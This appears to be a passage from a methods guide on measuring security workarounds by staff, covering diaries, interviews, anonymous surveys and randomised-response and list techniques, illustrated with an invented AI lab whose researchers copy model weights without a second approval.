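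*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) reports that some volunteers asked for extra diary forms before the study because they expected to need more than the 40 in the standard packet, but the most that anyone recorded was 40. Several said afterwards that they were most surprised by how few times they had logged in. Omissions like the one at the gate may explain part of the gap between what people expected and what they recorded, but the gap is still a reason to distrust an interviewee who says that a control interrupts them "fifty times a day".

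In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson gave 26 people a wearable digital diary and counted the use of physical keys as well as passwords and badges. On average, a quarter of participants' authentications used a physical token such as a car key. The NIST researchers had excluded an entry about unlocking a car because a key doesn't prove who is holding it, so the totals from the two studies measure different things.

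Much of what the NIST study found would look like good behaviour in a log. Computers there locked after 15 minutes without input. To prevent this, some people moved the mouse and one kept clicking "check mail", which telemetry would record as an attentive user at the keyboard. Others did less work. Sasse and colleagues report that some employees refused agency laptops or gave them back because of the extra logins, so co-workers waited days for answers when those employees travelled. Others put off small tasks in the evening because logging in remotely took too long. None of this leaves a log entry, and returning a laptop breaks no rule, so a count of violations would miss the lost work and delays entirely.

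The NIST study also shows why researchers have to know the local rule. Of the 23 diary-keepers, 16 kept some kind of written record of their passwords. NIST's policy required staff to safeguard their passwords but didn't forbid writing them down, so this wasn't necessarily a violation. The multinational company's policy did forbid it, so the 37 people who described doing it were breaking a rule.

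### Watching people at work

Smith, Koppel, Blythe and Kothari used observation and grounded theory to build a large collection of incidents in which people got round security controls. Smith and colleagues explain these incidents as "mismorphisms", cases where two pictures of the same situation differ in structure. When the nurse works under a colleague's login, the system treats the account as a person, while staff on the ward treat it as belonging to whoever is at the keyboard. Neither picture is careless, but they lead to different conclusions about who opened a record.

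An observer can see this mismatch directly. At the invented lab, an observer would see a researcher click "approve" on her own machine and then on an absent colleague's. Observers can also notice things that staff no longer think worth mentioning in an interview, such as a password on a whiteboard.

Observation is a poor way to find rare events. At the invented lab, 300 staff work about 65 days each in a quarter, or 19,500 person-days, and break the copying rule 60 times, which is one violation per 325 person-days. An observer watching a whole team of 12 at once would wait about 27 working days on average to see one, if the team were typical and being watched didn't change anyone's behavior. Staff on a busy ward may share a login several times a shift, so a few days of observation there could be enough to see it.

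A collection of incidents also has no denominator, so it can show that a workaround occurs in many workplaces, but not whether it is more common in hospitals than in banks.

### Running confidential interviews

The interviewer should come from outside the security team and the participants' chain of command. University researchers did the interviews at the multinational company. At NIST, some of the researchers worked for the same agency as the participants, so they made recording private logins optional and handed out blank envelopes for returning the diaries. A lab may not want an outsider to hear how its defences work. The university dealt with this concern by signing non-disclosure agreements with the companies.

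Participants need a promise as firm as the one the company gets. Kirlappos foresaw that an employer might ask to speak to people who had described risky behaviour, although the companies in his study did not follow up on what their staff reported. The security chief's assurance may not bind the legal or personnel departments, so a lab should put the promise in writing, from someone with authority over all three departments, before anyone gives an interview.

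Consent forms should promise confidentiality, not anonymity, since the interviewer knows who the participants are. The form should say who will hear the recording, when the researchers will destroy it and what the employer will receive. Kirlappos's group sent recordings to an outside transcription company, and the transcripts from the first company still contained identifying details when Kirlappos began his analysis, so he removed them as he worked. Participants can reasonably expect to know about such things before they agree.

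The hardest part of the consent form is saying what the interviewer will do on hearing about a theft or a continuing danger, such as a copy of model weights still on an exposed server. A promise of complete secrecy would prevent the interviewer from warning anyone, but if the form makes an exception, some people won't mention the copy. The interviewer could offer to pass on the server's location without naming the person who mentioned it, but the lab could then look up who had copied the file there. It's best to decide this in advance and state the exception narrowly, even though some people will be less candid.

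Managers can find out who took part in a study if participants book a slot in a shared calendar or are paid through payroll. It's safer for the researchers to send the invitations, take the bookings and pay participants themselves. They can also reduce volunteer bias by inviting a random selection of staff from each team and recording how many decline.

Alromaih and colleagues began their interviews with general questions about the job and then asked specific ones about security. In a pilot with three researchers, they had found questions that people might be afraid to answer honestly, and they reworded those so that participants could answer from another person's point of view. Asking "what do people here do when the approver is offline?" is less threatening than asking what the participant did. However, the interviewer can't tell whether the answer describes the participant or a colleague,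 or repeats office gossip, so the answers shouldn't be used to count rule-breakers.

Researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", when new interviews add no new codes. Alromaih and colleagues stopped when their 18th to 20th interviews produced no significant new codes. Stopping at saturation is sensible for understanding the main reasons people give, but it provides much less assurance that nothing is missing. If one in 20 interviewees would mention a particular practice, there's an 86% chance that three in a row won't mention it.

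Suppose only half of the invented lab's 30 rule-breakers would mention copying weights. Twenty interviews with randomly chosen staff would have about a 35% chance of missing the practice, and 60 interviews would have about a 3% chance. A lab looking for unknown routes out of the research environment should therefore keep interviewing well after the explanations start to repeat, and include people who use unusual systems.

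Two people should also code some of the same interviews and compare the results. Simple agreement can mislead, because most passages have nothing to do with any given code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 95% of passages but would have agreed on 90% by chance, kappa is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. Alromaih and colleagues report an average of 0.85 and count anything above 0.80 as strong. They also showed their findings to three randomly chosen participants, who confirmed them. A high kappa shows that the coders understood the labels in the same way, but it doesn't measure whether the interviewees told the truth.

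### Quotations that identify the speaker

Kirlappos's group removed the names of people, offices and companies from the transcripts. In a large multinational, this is most of what is needed to keep speakers from being identified. One published quotation mentions that the speaker had been off for a month earlier that year, which could be true of hundreds of people there but would probably identify someone in a team of a dozen.

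The same happens with details that seem to be about the work. Suppose a member of the invented lab's interpretability team says, "The run finished while I was at the conference, so I copied it from the hotel." Everyone on the team knows who went to the conference. Even without knowing that, the lab's security staff can search the transfer log for a copy from a hotel network. The more complete a lab's telemetry is, the less detail a quotation can safely contain, since staff can look up any time, file size or machine name it mentions.

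Participant numbers create another risk. The NIST researchers hid gender by writing "he/she", but they labelled all of a participant's quotations with the same number. Under one number, a participant described being reprimanded for leaving an identity card in a computer and also said they had never wanted an agency laptop. Whoever gave the reprimand could probably recognise the first remark and so attribute the second. Neither remark was very damaging, but the same label could have exposed someone who admitted copying model weights.

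A lab should therefore drop the numbers and publish few quotations. For each one, the researchers can ask whether a teammate, a manager or someone with access to the logs could work out who said it. "The second approver was unavailable" keeps the useful part of the hotel story and leaves out the conference and the hotel. The speaker should see the wording before the employer does, because they're the most likely to spot an identifying detail. Breakdowns by role need the same care. Alromaih and colleagues could describe their participants' ages, genders and jobs with little risk because the participants came from different industries, but the same details would identify most people in a small team.

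Removing so much detail makes the findings less useful. A manager who reads only that "staff sometimes find approvals slow" learns almost nothing. The researchers can avoid this by describing the control in detail and saying very little about the person. For instance, they can explain which approval step fails at night and which tool can't run inside the research environment.

### Are interviews just anecdotes?

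A sceptical security manager could reasonably object that interviews collect stories from people who chose to talk, and can't show whether 2% or 40% of staff borrow accounts. If she has the budget to fix one control, the stories don't show which fix would prevent the most violations, and she may choose based on the most vivid one. An employee who says the encrypted drive was too slow may just not have bothered to ask for one.

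A security manager shouldn't set her budget by the counts in the shadow-security paper, but the interviews can help her understand why people work around the rules. If new employees borrow accounts because their own take months to arrive, more training on password sharing won't help, but faster account creation might. Counting shared accounts in the logs may not reveal that reason. She can test the explanation by speeding up account creation for a few teams and checking whether they borrow accounts less often.

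A single credible story is also enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. If the lab believes that weights can't leave the research environment without a second approval, and one employee explains how they moved them out without it, the belief is wrong however rarely this happens. For a file that nobody can recover once it's stolen, the existence of a route may matter more than how often staff use it. The lab probably won't hear about the route through ordinary complaints. Eight of the 118 interviewees said the security concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed, and Kirlappos and colleagues warn that silence from staff does not mean security is working.

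Interviews can also show an analyst what to search for. The story about the absent employee's email suggests looking for accounts that are active while their owners are on leave. The trick with file extensions suggests comparing each attachment's extension with its contents. One interviewee moved large files to a laptop when the network was slow and put them back at the end of the day, which would appear as big downloads followed by uploads of the same files. The thesis on the Dutch hospital used interviews first, then logs.

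Searches based on interviews let the lab count the workarounds that interviewees describe. But if nobody mentions a workaround because it could get them fired, no analyst will write a search for it.

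## Anonymous surveys of staff

Staff who keep quiet about a workaround in interviews may still admit to it in an anonymous survey. A survey also lets a researcher ask everyone the same question and calculate what share say yes. Because the survey is anonymous, however, the researcher cannot ask respondents what they meant or find out who chose not to answer.

### Unapproved software at a Dutch firm

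*Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm. The survey was about "shadow IT", the hardware, software and services that people use for work without the organisation's approval. The branch has more than 5,000 employees. In April and May 2023 the researchers invited 2,000 of them through mailing lists, put up flyers in the offices and raffled two gift cards and two goodie bags. Of the 638 people who started the survey, 458 finished it. The researchers excluded eight whose completion times were far from the average and analysed the other 450.

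The table gives the share of those 450 who reported at least one example of each type.

| | Client projects | General work tasks | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications they installed themselves | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Unapproved cloud services | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| Tools they built themselves | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Another 24% said they used private devices or personal email for work, a question that overlaps with the others.

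The firm's policy forbids outside tools for business tasks but implicitly allows them for private ones, so most of what the right-hand column shows breaks no rule. Monitoring can detect a tool on a laptop but not whether the employee uses it for work, so only the staff could provide that information.

Even the 64% isn't a rate of workarounds, because the firm lets people install extra software if they type in a justification, and some clients insist on a particular program. When van Acken and colleagues interviewed 32 of the respondents, 17 were also unfamiliar with the firm's policy, so their unapproved tools don't count as workarounds.

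The interviews did explain some of the numbers. Ten people said no approved tool did what they needed, and eight said they were used to a program after years of working with it. One avoided asking the IT department because it might refuse, leaving them unable to do the client's work. The researchers couldn't recruit anyone from the IT department for an interview, although about eight of its staff had answered the survey. This gap is unfortunate because IT staff know the controls best and some had reported specialised storage tools of their own.

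### Asking about the act

Six of the interviewees believed the firm already supplied everything they needed, yet described tools it hadn't approved. If a survey had asked them whether they followed the software policy, they would honestly have said yes. Kurowski (2020), in *Response biases in policy compliance research*, found a similar bias in existing questionnaires. People who think their behaviour is secure may believe they comply with a policy when they don't.

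A survey question should therefore describe the act without mentioning the policy. The invented lab could ask, "In the last three months, did you copy any model weights out of the research environment before a second person had approved the copy?" Respondents could answer that they made no such copies, that every copy was approved first, that they copied weights before approval once, that they did so more than once, or that they would rather not say.

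The lab needs to count staff who made no copies separately from those who made copies without breaking the rule. Suppose 180 people reply, 90 of them made no copies and nine admit a violation. The violation rate is 5% of everyone who replied but 10% of those who made copies. A follow-up question could ask those nine whether they knew at the time that they needed approval first, to separate workarounds from mistakes.

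Respondents can misunderstand even carefully worded questions. Van Acken and colleagues tested their questions in three pilot rounds and then compared the two best versions. Some support staff, who mainly do internal work, still answered the section on client projects, possibly because they had misread it.

Using an established questionnaire would save effort, but there is little agreement on which one to use. *Technical Annex Evidence Reviews*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes an analysis of 688 publications that surveyed people about security behaviour. Together, these publications used 984 "constructs", the underlying qualities, such as confidence or fear of punishment, that a set of questions is meant to measure, so two surveys intended to measure compliance may have very little in common.

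### Asking what someone would do

Asking staff about past violations means asking them to confess, however neutral the wording. In *Productive Security*, Beautement, Becker and colleagues (2016) avoided this by describing realistic situations to staff at a large multinational company and asking what they would do. The team, which included two researchers from the 118 shadow-security interviews, again began with interviews and based the situations on problems that employees described. The researchers report that the company used the results to set policy.

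*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017), a second analysis of 608 responses, describes the format in more detail. Each employee saw three or four scenarios that fitted their role. In one, IT problems prevent someone from sending data to a client securely. Every answer involved either some non-compliance or a hidden drawback, and several interviewees had done and justified each one. No answer made an employee look perfect, which removed one of the easiest ways to please the researcher.

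Restricting the answers also excludes the one some people would truthfully give. An employee in the sales division called one scenario a "no-win situation" and said that the only permissible course was not to send the data. Another wanted the option of reporting the faulty connection and waiting for someone to fix it. The share of staff who chose an insecure option therefore does not measure how many would have broken the rule.

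Becker and colleagues got some of their most useful material from the optional comment box, which 267 people filled in. One employee in the operations division wrote that teams there shared logins to certain systems as "existing best practice", because individual logins might not work. A security manager could act on that comment without knowing who wrote it.

The researchers used the answers to sort staff into types. "Hierarchists", for example, rely on the official systems, while "fatalists" feel that their own actions make little difference. About 63% of the sales division were hierarchists, against 40% of the whole company. In operations, 55% of the people with the most developed attitude to security were fatalists. These differences matter to a company planning one training course for everybody. The company-wide percentages add up to about 140%, so they can't be read as separate shares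 of the staff. Presumably an employee whose answers tied between two types counts under both.

Becker, Parkin and Sasse checked the sorting in a separate paper, *Measuring the Success of Context-Aware Security Behaviour Surveys* (2017). Two people coded the free-text comments from surveys at two organisations to see whether the comments supported the types. The coders mostly agreed strongly with each other, but the paper concludes that some of the groupings are questionable. Staff also rated how appropriate the scenarios were, and the ratings were higher at the second organisation, so the researchers seem to have improved at writing them.

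A lab could write a scenario about the researcher whose approver was asleep. The options might be to lose the night's run, to copy the weights and seek approval in the morning, or to have a colleague who isn't an authorised approver approve the request. Suppose 30% of staff say they would copy first. To estimate prevalence, the lab also needs to know how many people face this choice, which it would have to learn from another source. If one in five do in a given quarter, then 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of staff would be expected to copy the weights before getting approval. This assumes that people act as they predict and that those who face the choice are as likely to copy first as everyone else.

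### Where the headline figures come from

Security companies often publish far higher figures than the invented lab's 10%. The HIPAA Journal's *Survey Reveals 65% of Employees Take Security Shortcuts* covers an October 2024 survey by the polling firm Censuswide for CyberArk, which sells access management. Of more than 14,000 employees in six countries, 65% said they often bypassed security policies to be more productive and make their lives easier. BetaNews' *83 percent of IT and engineering professionals bypass security controls* takes its figure from Tailscale's survey of 1,000 IT, security and engineering professionals in North America. Tailscale sells an alternative to the older remote-access networks that it criticises in the survey. IT Pro's older article, *Staff forced to bypass security controls*, gives 68%, from a survey of 130 technology and compliance professionals by IT Governance,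 a training company and publisher.

Part of the difference comes from who answered the surveys. Engineers and IT staff run into more access controls than most employees, and they know more ways around them. Almost all of CyberArk's respondents had privileged access or could see sensitive data. IT Pro presents its 68% as a share of "employees", though everyone in the sample worked in technology or compliance.

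The wording makes a bigger difference. The shortcuts that CyberArk's respondents admitted to included forwarding work email to a personal account and using a personal device as a Wi-Fi hotspot. Both may be against the rules, but neither is much like copying a model without approval. IT Governance didn't ask how people bypassed controls. CyberArk also found that 38% of employees said their employer either had no policy on putting sensitive data into AI tools or had one that people sometimes or always ignored. The combined figure doesn't show how many of them had no policy to ignore.

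None of the three articles states the period its headline figure covers, though a longer period can raise the rate a great deal. If every employee has a 10% chance of using a workaround in any given quarter, independently of what they did before, 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) will have used one at least once after five years. The company could truthfully report either 10% or 88%, depending on whether its survey asked about the last quarter or about "ever".

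Each sponsor also sells something that a high figure makes more attractive. Tailscale's chief executive said that the tools need to change, not the people. This doesn't mean anyone invented the numbers, but the sponsor chooses the questions and which results go in the press release.

An employer couldn't learn how its own staff behave from even a perfect survey of this kind. With 14,000 respondents chosen at random, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point, but the result would be an average over thousands of workplaces. If half of them had a rate of 90% and half a rate of 40%, the average would be 65%, and any lab that assumed it was typical would be wrong. The 65% also happens to be close to the 64% at the Dutch firm, but that figure is for people who had installed their own software for a client project, whether or not they thought they were bypassing anything.

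### The people who don't reply

Surveying one employer's own staff avoids the averaging problem, but some people still won't answer. Suppose that 180 of the invented lab's 300 staff reply to an anonymous survey and nine of them admit to a violation. Dividing 9 by 180 gives an estimate of 5%, but this assumes that the 120 who didn't reply behave like the 180 who did, and the survey provides no evidence of that.

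Without the assumption, and even if every reply is true, the lab can say only this:

lowest possible rate = 9 ÷ 300 = 3%

highest possible rate = (9 + 120) ÷ 300 = 43%

The lower figure is right if none of the 120 people who didn't reply broke the rule, and the higher one is right if all of them did. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of staff who didn't reply, so better questions can't narrow it. If 270 people had replied, the gap would be 10 points.

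A manager may reasonably find 43% absurd, so it's more useful to ask how much more often the staff who didn't reply would have to break the rule. If they broke it at twice the rate of those who replied, the overall rate would be 7%. To bring the overall rate to the lab's true 10%, they would have to break it at three and a half times the rate, which isn't far-fetched if some avoided the survey because they had something to hide. But the survey could also overestimate the rate if staff who resent the rule are the most eager to reply and complain about it.

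The usual margin of error doesn't account for any of this. For nine out of 180, the standard formula gives a narrow range of roughly 3% to 9%, which doesn't include the true figure. The formula measures chance variation in random sampling, but these 180 people chose to respond.

If some replies are false, the limits widen further. Any of the 171 people who denied a violation might be lying, so the survey can't set an upper limit on the violation rate. The lower limit could also be wrong, because if 2% of the people who followed the rule ticked the wrong box, about three of the nine admissions would be mistakes. As with false alarms in the logs, a small error rate matters a lot when the behaviour is rare.

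The same calculation for the Dutch firm shows how much the 64% depends on who replied. The 64% is 288 of the 2,000 people invited. If all the replies were true, between 14% and 92% of the invited staff had installed their own software for client projects. Van Acken and colleagues compared their sample with the firm's workforce. Support staff made up 7.8% of respondents but about 16.6% of the organisation, and client-facing staff were somewhat over-represented. Reweighting the departments could correct for that, but not for differences between people in the same department who answered the survey and those who didn't.

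Anonymity makes it harder to chase replies because the researchers don't know whom to remind. They can send every reminder to everyone, or ask people to submit the survey in one place and tick off their name in another, with nothing to connect the two. The researchers would then know who hadn't replied without knowing what anyone had said, though a list of those who hadn't replied could make staff nervous if their manager held it.

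### Who hands out the survey

Staff are probably more likely to reply, and to reply frankly, if they trust whoever is asking. In *Case Study*, Hielscher, Friedauer and colleagues surveyed a 700-person site of a German automotive supplier in 2022. The works council, the elected body that represents employees in a German workplace, distributed the survey, and the researchers received 182 valid responses, or 26% of the site. They tried a long version and a shorter one. The shorter one had a higher completion rate, probably because the long one included a vocabulary test on terms such as "vishing" and dozens of statements about email.

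Hielscher and colleagues wanted to know which security rules got in the way of people's work. Sixty-five employees named 125 causes of friction. Logins and passwords came up most often (35), followed by limits on transferring data (16), limits on devices (16) and web filters (15). One person said the site's laboratories weren't connected to the internal network, which made moving data a daily obstacle.

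The researchers were surprised by how openly staff criticised the rules. They attribute this to some combination of the works council, which employees trusted, and their own position as independent academics who would keep the data safe, but they admit they aren't certain. The case study had no comparison group, so it can't show that staff would have given more guarded answers to another distributor. A lab could test this by randomly assigning staff to receive the same survey from either the security team or an outside university, then comparing the number of admissions.

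Criticising a rule is also easier than admitting to breaking one. Hielscher and colleagues report no rate of workarounds, but two statements in their questionnaire come close to providing one. Staff said whether they *may* download any file that helps them do their job, and separately whether they *do*. Someone who rejects the first statement and agrees with the second has described a workaround without using the word. Counting those pairs of answers would be a fairly gentle way to measure workarounds.

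The company didn't act on the findings. The researchers offered to help, for instance by advising it to introduce password managers, but changes in the organisation's politics got in the way. They argue that it can be unethical to uncover friction and then ignore it. Staff who see nothing change after one survey also have less reason to answer the next.

### How an anonymous answer gets its name back

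Staff may trust a survey that isn't anonymous, and surveys often collect more about people than their designers intend. The long version at the German site invited people to leave an email address for a follow-up. It also asked them to make up a code from letters in their parents' first names, their mother's year of birth and their favourite colour, and told them that this still guaranteed their anonymity. But anyone who had the answers and knew a respondent's family could work out most of the code. For those who left an address, the survey was confidential at best. Hielscher and colleagues did delete potentially identifying data after combining the results.

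Background questions can identify people even without a name or a code. The case study reports its respondents' age band, gender, education, remote working, working hours and whether they lead a team. Those answers allow 480 combinations, and only 182 people responded, so many probably gave a unique combination. The questionnaire also asked for exact ages. The researchers published only separate totals for each question, which exposes almost nobody, but someone with the raw file and a staff list could have matched some rows to people. The simplest protection is to leave out any background question that won't affect a decision.

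Small groups are a problem in the published results too. If a lab reports that four of the five people who replied from one team admitted a violation, every member of that team is under suspicion. Many organisations respond by publishing nothing about groups with fewer than, say, ten replies, but readers can still work out some of the missing figures by subtraction. Suppose a department has 46 replies and five admissions, and the report also covers its three larger teams, which have 40 replies and two admissions between them. Anyone can work out that the remaining team, which the report left out to protect its members, has six replies and three admissions. A minimum size also fails when everyone gives the same answer, because if all 12 people in a team admit something, their manager knows what each of them did.

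Van Acken and colleagues published only aggregated survey results, and added a little random noise to the firm's staffing figures so that readers couldn't identify the firm. But they also report that a few of the IT staff used their own storage devices. Only about eight people from that department took part, so a colleague who knows who owns such a device might recognise these respondents.

Technical records can also reveal who answered a survey. The researchers at the Dutch firm set their survey platform not to store IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's connection, but they couldn't control what an employer records. Suppose the invented lab's network log shows that one laptop opened the survey site at 14:07, and the survey file contains an answer that took 12 minutes and was submitted at 14:19. Anyone with both records can work out who gave the answer, which neither record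 shows alone. The lab can reduce the risk by having an outside body host the survey, letting people answer on their own phones at home, and storing only the date of each reply.

A personal link for each employee has the same problem, since whoever sent the links can tell who used which. But without such links a person can answer several times, and with nine admissions in total, one annoyed employee who submits the form four times would change the result a lot. Letting staff draw a single-use code from a box would prevent repeats without recording who has which code. A raffle needs an address for the prize, so its entry form should be separate from the survey.

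### Flattering answers on untraceable forms

*I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, persists to some extent in anonymous online surveys. One comparison it cites found that people made more embarrassing admissions when they filled in a form on a computer themselves, but later meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found that the method of collecting answers made a negligible difference.

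One explanation is that some people flatter themselves in their answers to impress whoever reads them, while others do it to think well of themselves. Anonymity should weaken the first motive, but the second will remain.

Abels and colleagues developed a scale to measure how prone a group of respondents is to this bias on security questions. Respondents mark 13 statements true or false, such as "I never ignore software update reminders". Each describes either admirable behaviour that few people manage or bad behaviour that many people engage in. A respondent who claims nearly all of the admirable behaviour and none of the bad is probably exaggerating. In a test on 824 people in the US, scores had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on a widely used general scale of social desirability. People who exaggerate their good manners are therefore somewhat more likely to exaggerate their security habits,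 but the two tendencies are far from identical.

A lab could add the 13 statements to its survey, but it couldn't compare its scores with the published baseline, because Abels and colleagues excluded anyone with a background in computer science. An early pilot had suggested that such people see the behaviours differently. People with that background gave reading terms and conditions a median rating of 6 on a seven-point scale of social desirability, while the others gave it 4. Someone can also score high honestly, since a person with a password manager may really use a different password for every account. A meta-analysis that the researchers cite found no consistent link between scores on older scales of this type and behaviour in economic games. The scale is therefore more useful as a warning about a whole sample than for correcting individual answers.

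People may answer more honestly about their peers than about themselves. *Liar, liar, pants on fire!* (2022) compared several ways of studying software piracy. Surveys that asked people about their own behaviour showed high social desirability bias, while surveys about their peers, and an experiment that observed what people did, showed none. Piracy resembles a security workaround in that many people do it and few are proud of it. But peer reports, like second-hand stories in interviews, are hard to count because a whole team may be describing the same colleague.

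Ashenden (2018), in *In their own words*, tried to reduce the bias by taking a survey's vocabulary from employees instead of the security department. She first held 11 in-depth interviews using repertory grids, a psychology technique in which people compare familiar examples and explain in their own terms how they differ. She then used the results to design the survey, which 115 employees answered. Respondents may find it harder to guess which answer the security department would like when the questions use their colleagues' words.

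None of these techniques removes the risk to someone whose honest answer could end their career, so statisticians have also developed questions that hide each person's answer even from the researcher.

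## Survey methods that hide each person's answer

An anonymous survey protects staff only as long as nobody can link a form to a name, whereas randomised response still gives some protection if somebody can. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys in which people refuse to answer, or lie, because the truth would reveal too much. Each person's answer depends partly on a random outcome that only that person knows.

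### Warner's spinner

Suppose the invented lab uses Warner's method to ask about copying model weights. Each employee gets a spinner. Three-quarters of the dial is labeled "In the last three months, I copied weights out of the research environment before a second person had approved it." The remaining quarter is labeled "In the last three months, I did not do this." The employee spins where nobody can see, then says only whether the statement the spinner lands on is true of them.

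Each person spins a spinner out of the surveyor's sight. It stops on either "I broke the rule" or "I followed the rule," and the person says whether that statement is true of them. A researcher who broke the rule says yes if the spinner stops on the first statement, and a colleague who followed it says yes if it stops on the second, so the surveyor can't tell for certain from a yes whether someone broke the rule.

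Call the share of staff who broke the rule π, the chance that the spinner stops on the first statement p, and the share of yes answers λ. The yes answers come from rule-breakers who got the first statement and from everyone else who got the second:

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The lab chose p and can count λ, so it can solve for π:

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose 180 people reply, 10% of them broke the rule and p is 0.75. On average, 13.5 of the 18 rule-breakers will say yes, and so will 40.5 of the other 162 people. That makes 54 yes answers, or 30%, so the estimate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 10%, the true rate.

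In any one survey, though, the count will differ from 54 by chance, and nine fewer yes answers would bring the estimate down to zero. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value:

standard error = √(λ(1 − λ) ÷ n) ÷ (2p − 1) = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 180) ÷ 0.5 = 0.068

The standard error is 6.8 percentage points, against 2.2 for a direct question that everybody answers truthfully. Two standard errors either side of 10% gives a range from about −4% to 24%, so the lab can't rule out a true rate of zero. Warner notes that estimates can fall outside the possible range, though he calls this a remote possibility in large samples. With 180 replies and these rates, about one survey in 16 would produce a negative estimate.

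These figures treat the 180 replies as a sample from a very large staff. Correcting for the lab's actual size of 300 would cut the direct question's error to 1.4 points but the spinner's only to 6.6, because nearly all of the spinner's error comes from its randomness and very little from who happened to reply. Warner calculates that for a rate of 50% and the same spinner, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. The ratio is higher for rare behaviour, and at a rate of 10% the lab would need 1,680 spinner replies to match 180 direct ones.

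The method is too imprecise to be useful for small research groups. In a team of 12 with the same 10% rate, the standard error is 26 points. For the difference between two teams of 40, it is still about 20 points. The lab could repeat the survey every quarter and average the results. If the rate held steady, four rounds would bring the company-wide standard error under 4 points, enough to distinguish 10% from zero, but this would take a year.

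The lab can reduce the error by choosing a spinner that stops on the first statement more often, but this gives respondents less privacy. The table shows both effects for the same 180 replies and 10% rate.

| Chance of the first statement (p) | Chance that someone who says yes broke the rule | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14% | 18.4 points |
| 0.75 | 25% | 6.8 points |
| 0.9 | 50% | 3.6 points |
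| 1 (a direct question) | 100% | 2.2 points |

At a probability of 0.5, the answers would contain no information. At 0.75, a yes raises the chance that the speaker broke the rule from 10% to 25%, so an employee who worked this out might still prefer to say no.

### Coins and birthdays

Many surveys now use a simpler version of randomized response called forced response. Each person tosses a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads or if they broke the rule, and otherwise says no. On average, half the staff say yes because of the coin, so if λ is the expected share who say yes and π is the share who broke the rule, λ = 0.5 + 0.5π and π = 2λ − 1.

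At the lab, "no" would be a safe answer, since only someone who followed the rule should give it. Rule-breakers therefore have a reason to say no whatever the coin shows, and people who followed the rule may dislike saying yes to something they didn't do. If 5% of the staff always said no, the lab's expected estimate would fall from 10% to 4.5%, and if 10% did, it would fall below zero.

The crosswise model has no obviously safe answer. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, describe how it works: people see a sensitive question and a harmless one together, and say only whether their two answers are the same. The lab's form could ask:

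- A: In the last three months, did you copy any model weights out of the research environment before a second person had approved the copy?
- B: Is your mother's birthday in January, February or March?

Staff tick "same" if they would answer yes to both or no to both, and "different" otherwise. About a quarter of mothers have a birthday in those months, so the lab can use Warner's formula with p = 0.25 and λ as the share who tick "same". If the true rate were 10%, 70% of staff would tick "same". The standard error is again 6.8 points.

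Respondents don't need a coin or a spinner, so the method suits an online form. But a colleague who sees someone's form and knows their mother's birthday can work out their answer to question A with certainty. The lab could instead ask staff to think of a friend's birthday without saying which friend.

### Counting items on a list

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. The lab would randomly split its 180 respondents into two groups of 90. The first group would see three statements about the last three months:

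- I skipped lunch to finish a piece of work.
- I discussed a work problem with a friend or partner.
- I read a technical paper at a weekend.

The second group would see the same three statements plus "I copied model weights out of the research environment before a second person had approved the copy." If the first group averages 1.5 statements and the second averages 1.6, the difference of 0.1 means 10% copied weights without approval.

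The harmless statements add a lot of noise. If each is true of half the staff, independently of the others, the standard error is about 13 points, nearly twice the spinner's. The list also fails to protect a rule-breaker for whom all three harmless statements are true, because answering "four" reveals the rule-breaking. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016), reduced this risk by choosing statements unlikely to be true of the same person, such as paying union dues and giving money to the conservative Tea Party movement. At a lab, the harmless statements should also be impossible for the employer to check. If one were "I contacted the IT help desk", anyone with the help desk's records could subtract it from the total.

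A double list uses the replies more efficiently. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used one to ask paid survey workers on the platform Prolific whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. Everyone in the list condition saw two lists, one of which, chosen at random, contained the sensitive statement. Each person therefore belonged to the group that saw the statement for one list and to the group that didn't for the other. People had to get a practice count right before they could start.

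The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a 95% range of 9.7% to 18.7%. A separate group who were asked directly gave an estimate of 11.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. The list estimate had a standard error of about 2.3 points with 1,996 people, while the direct estimate had a standard error of about 1.4 points with only 504. With the lab's 180 replies, an equally efficient double list would have a standard error of about 7.6 points.

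Sehgal and colleagues also obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to the workers' records on the platform. Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly users. If the 408 are typical of such users, at least 43% of the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, so the list seems to have picked up only a little of the use that the direct question missed. But the 408 averaged about 1,700 submissions each, and a single misclassified submission would be enough to count a worker as having used ChatGPT on a study. Some survey respondents may also have forgotten a use from years ago. And since the question covered permitted uses as well as forbidden ones, many people may not have found it embarrassing.

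### Asking about colleagues

A lab can also ask staff about their colleagues instead of themselves: "Think of the five people you work with most closely. In the last three months, how many of them copied model weights out of the research environment before a second person had approved the copy?" If 180 people reply and their answers add up to 90, the reported rate is 90 ÷ (180 × 5), or 10%.

That figure is right only if people know what their colleagues do. If they know of 40% of the violations, the estimate will be 4%. As with second-hand stories in interviews, several people may report the same copy. The 900 reports also describe at most 300 people, so they provide much less information than reports on 900 different people would.

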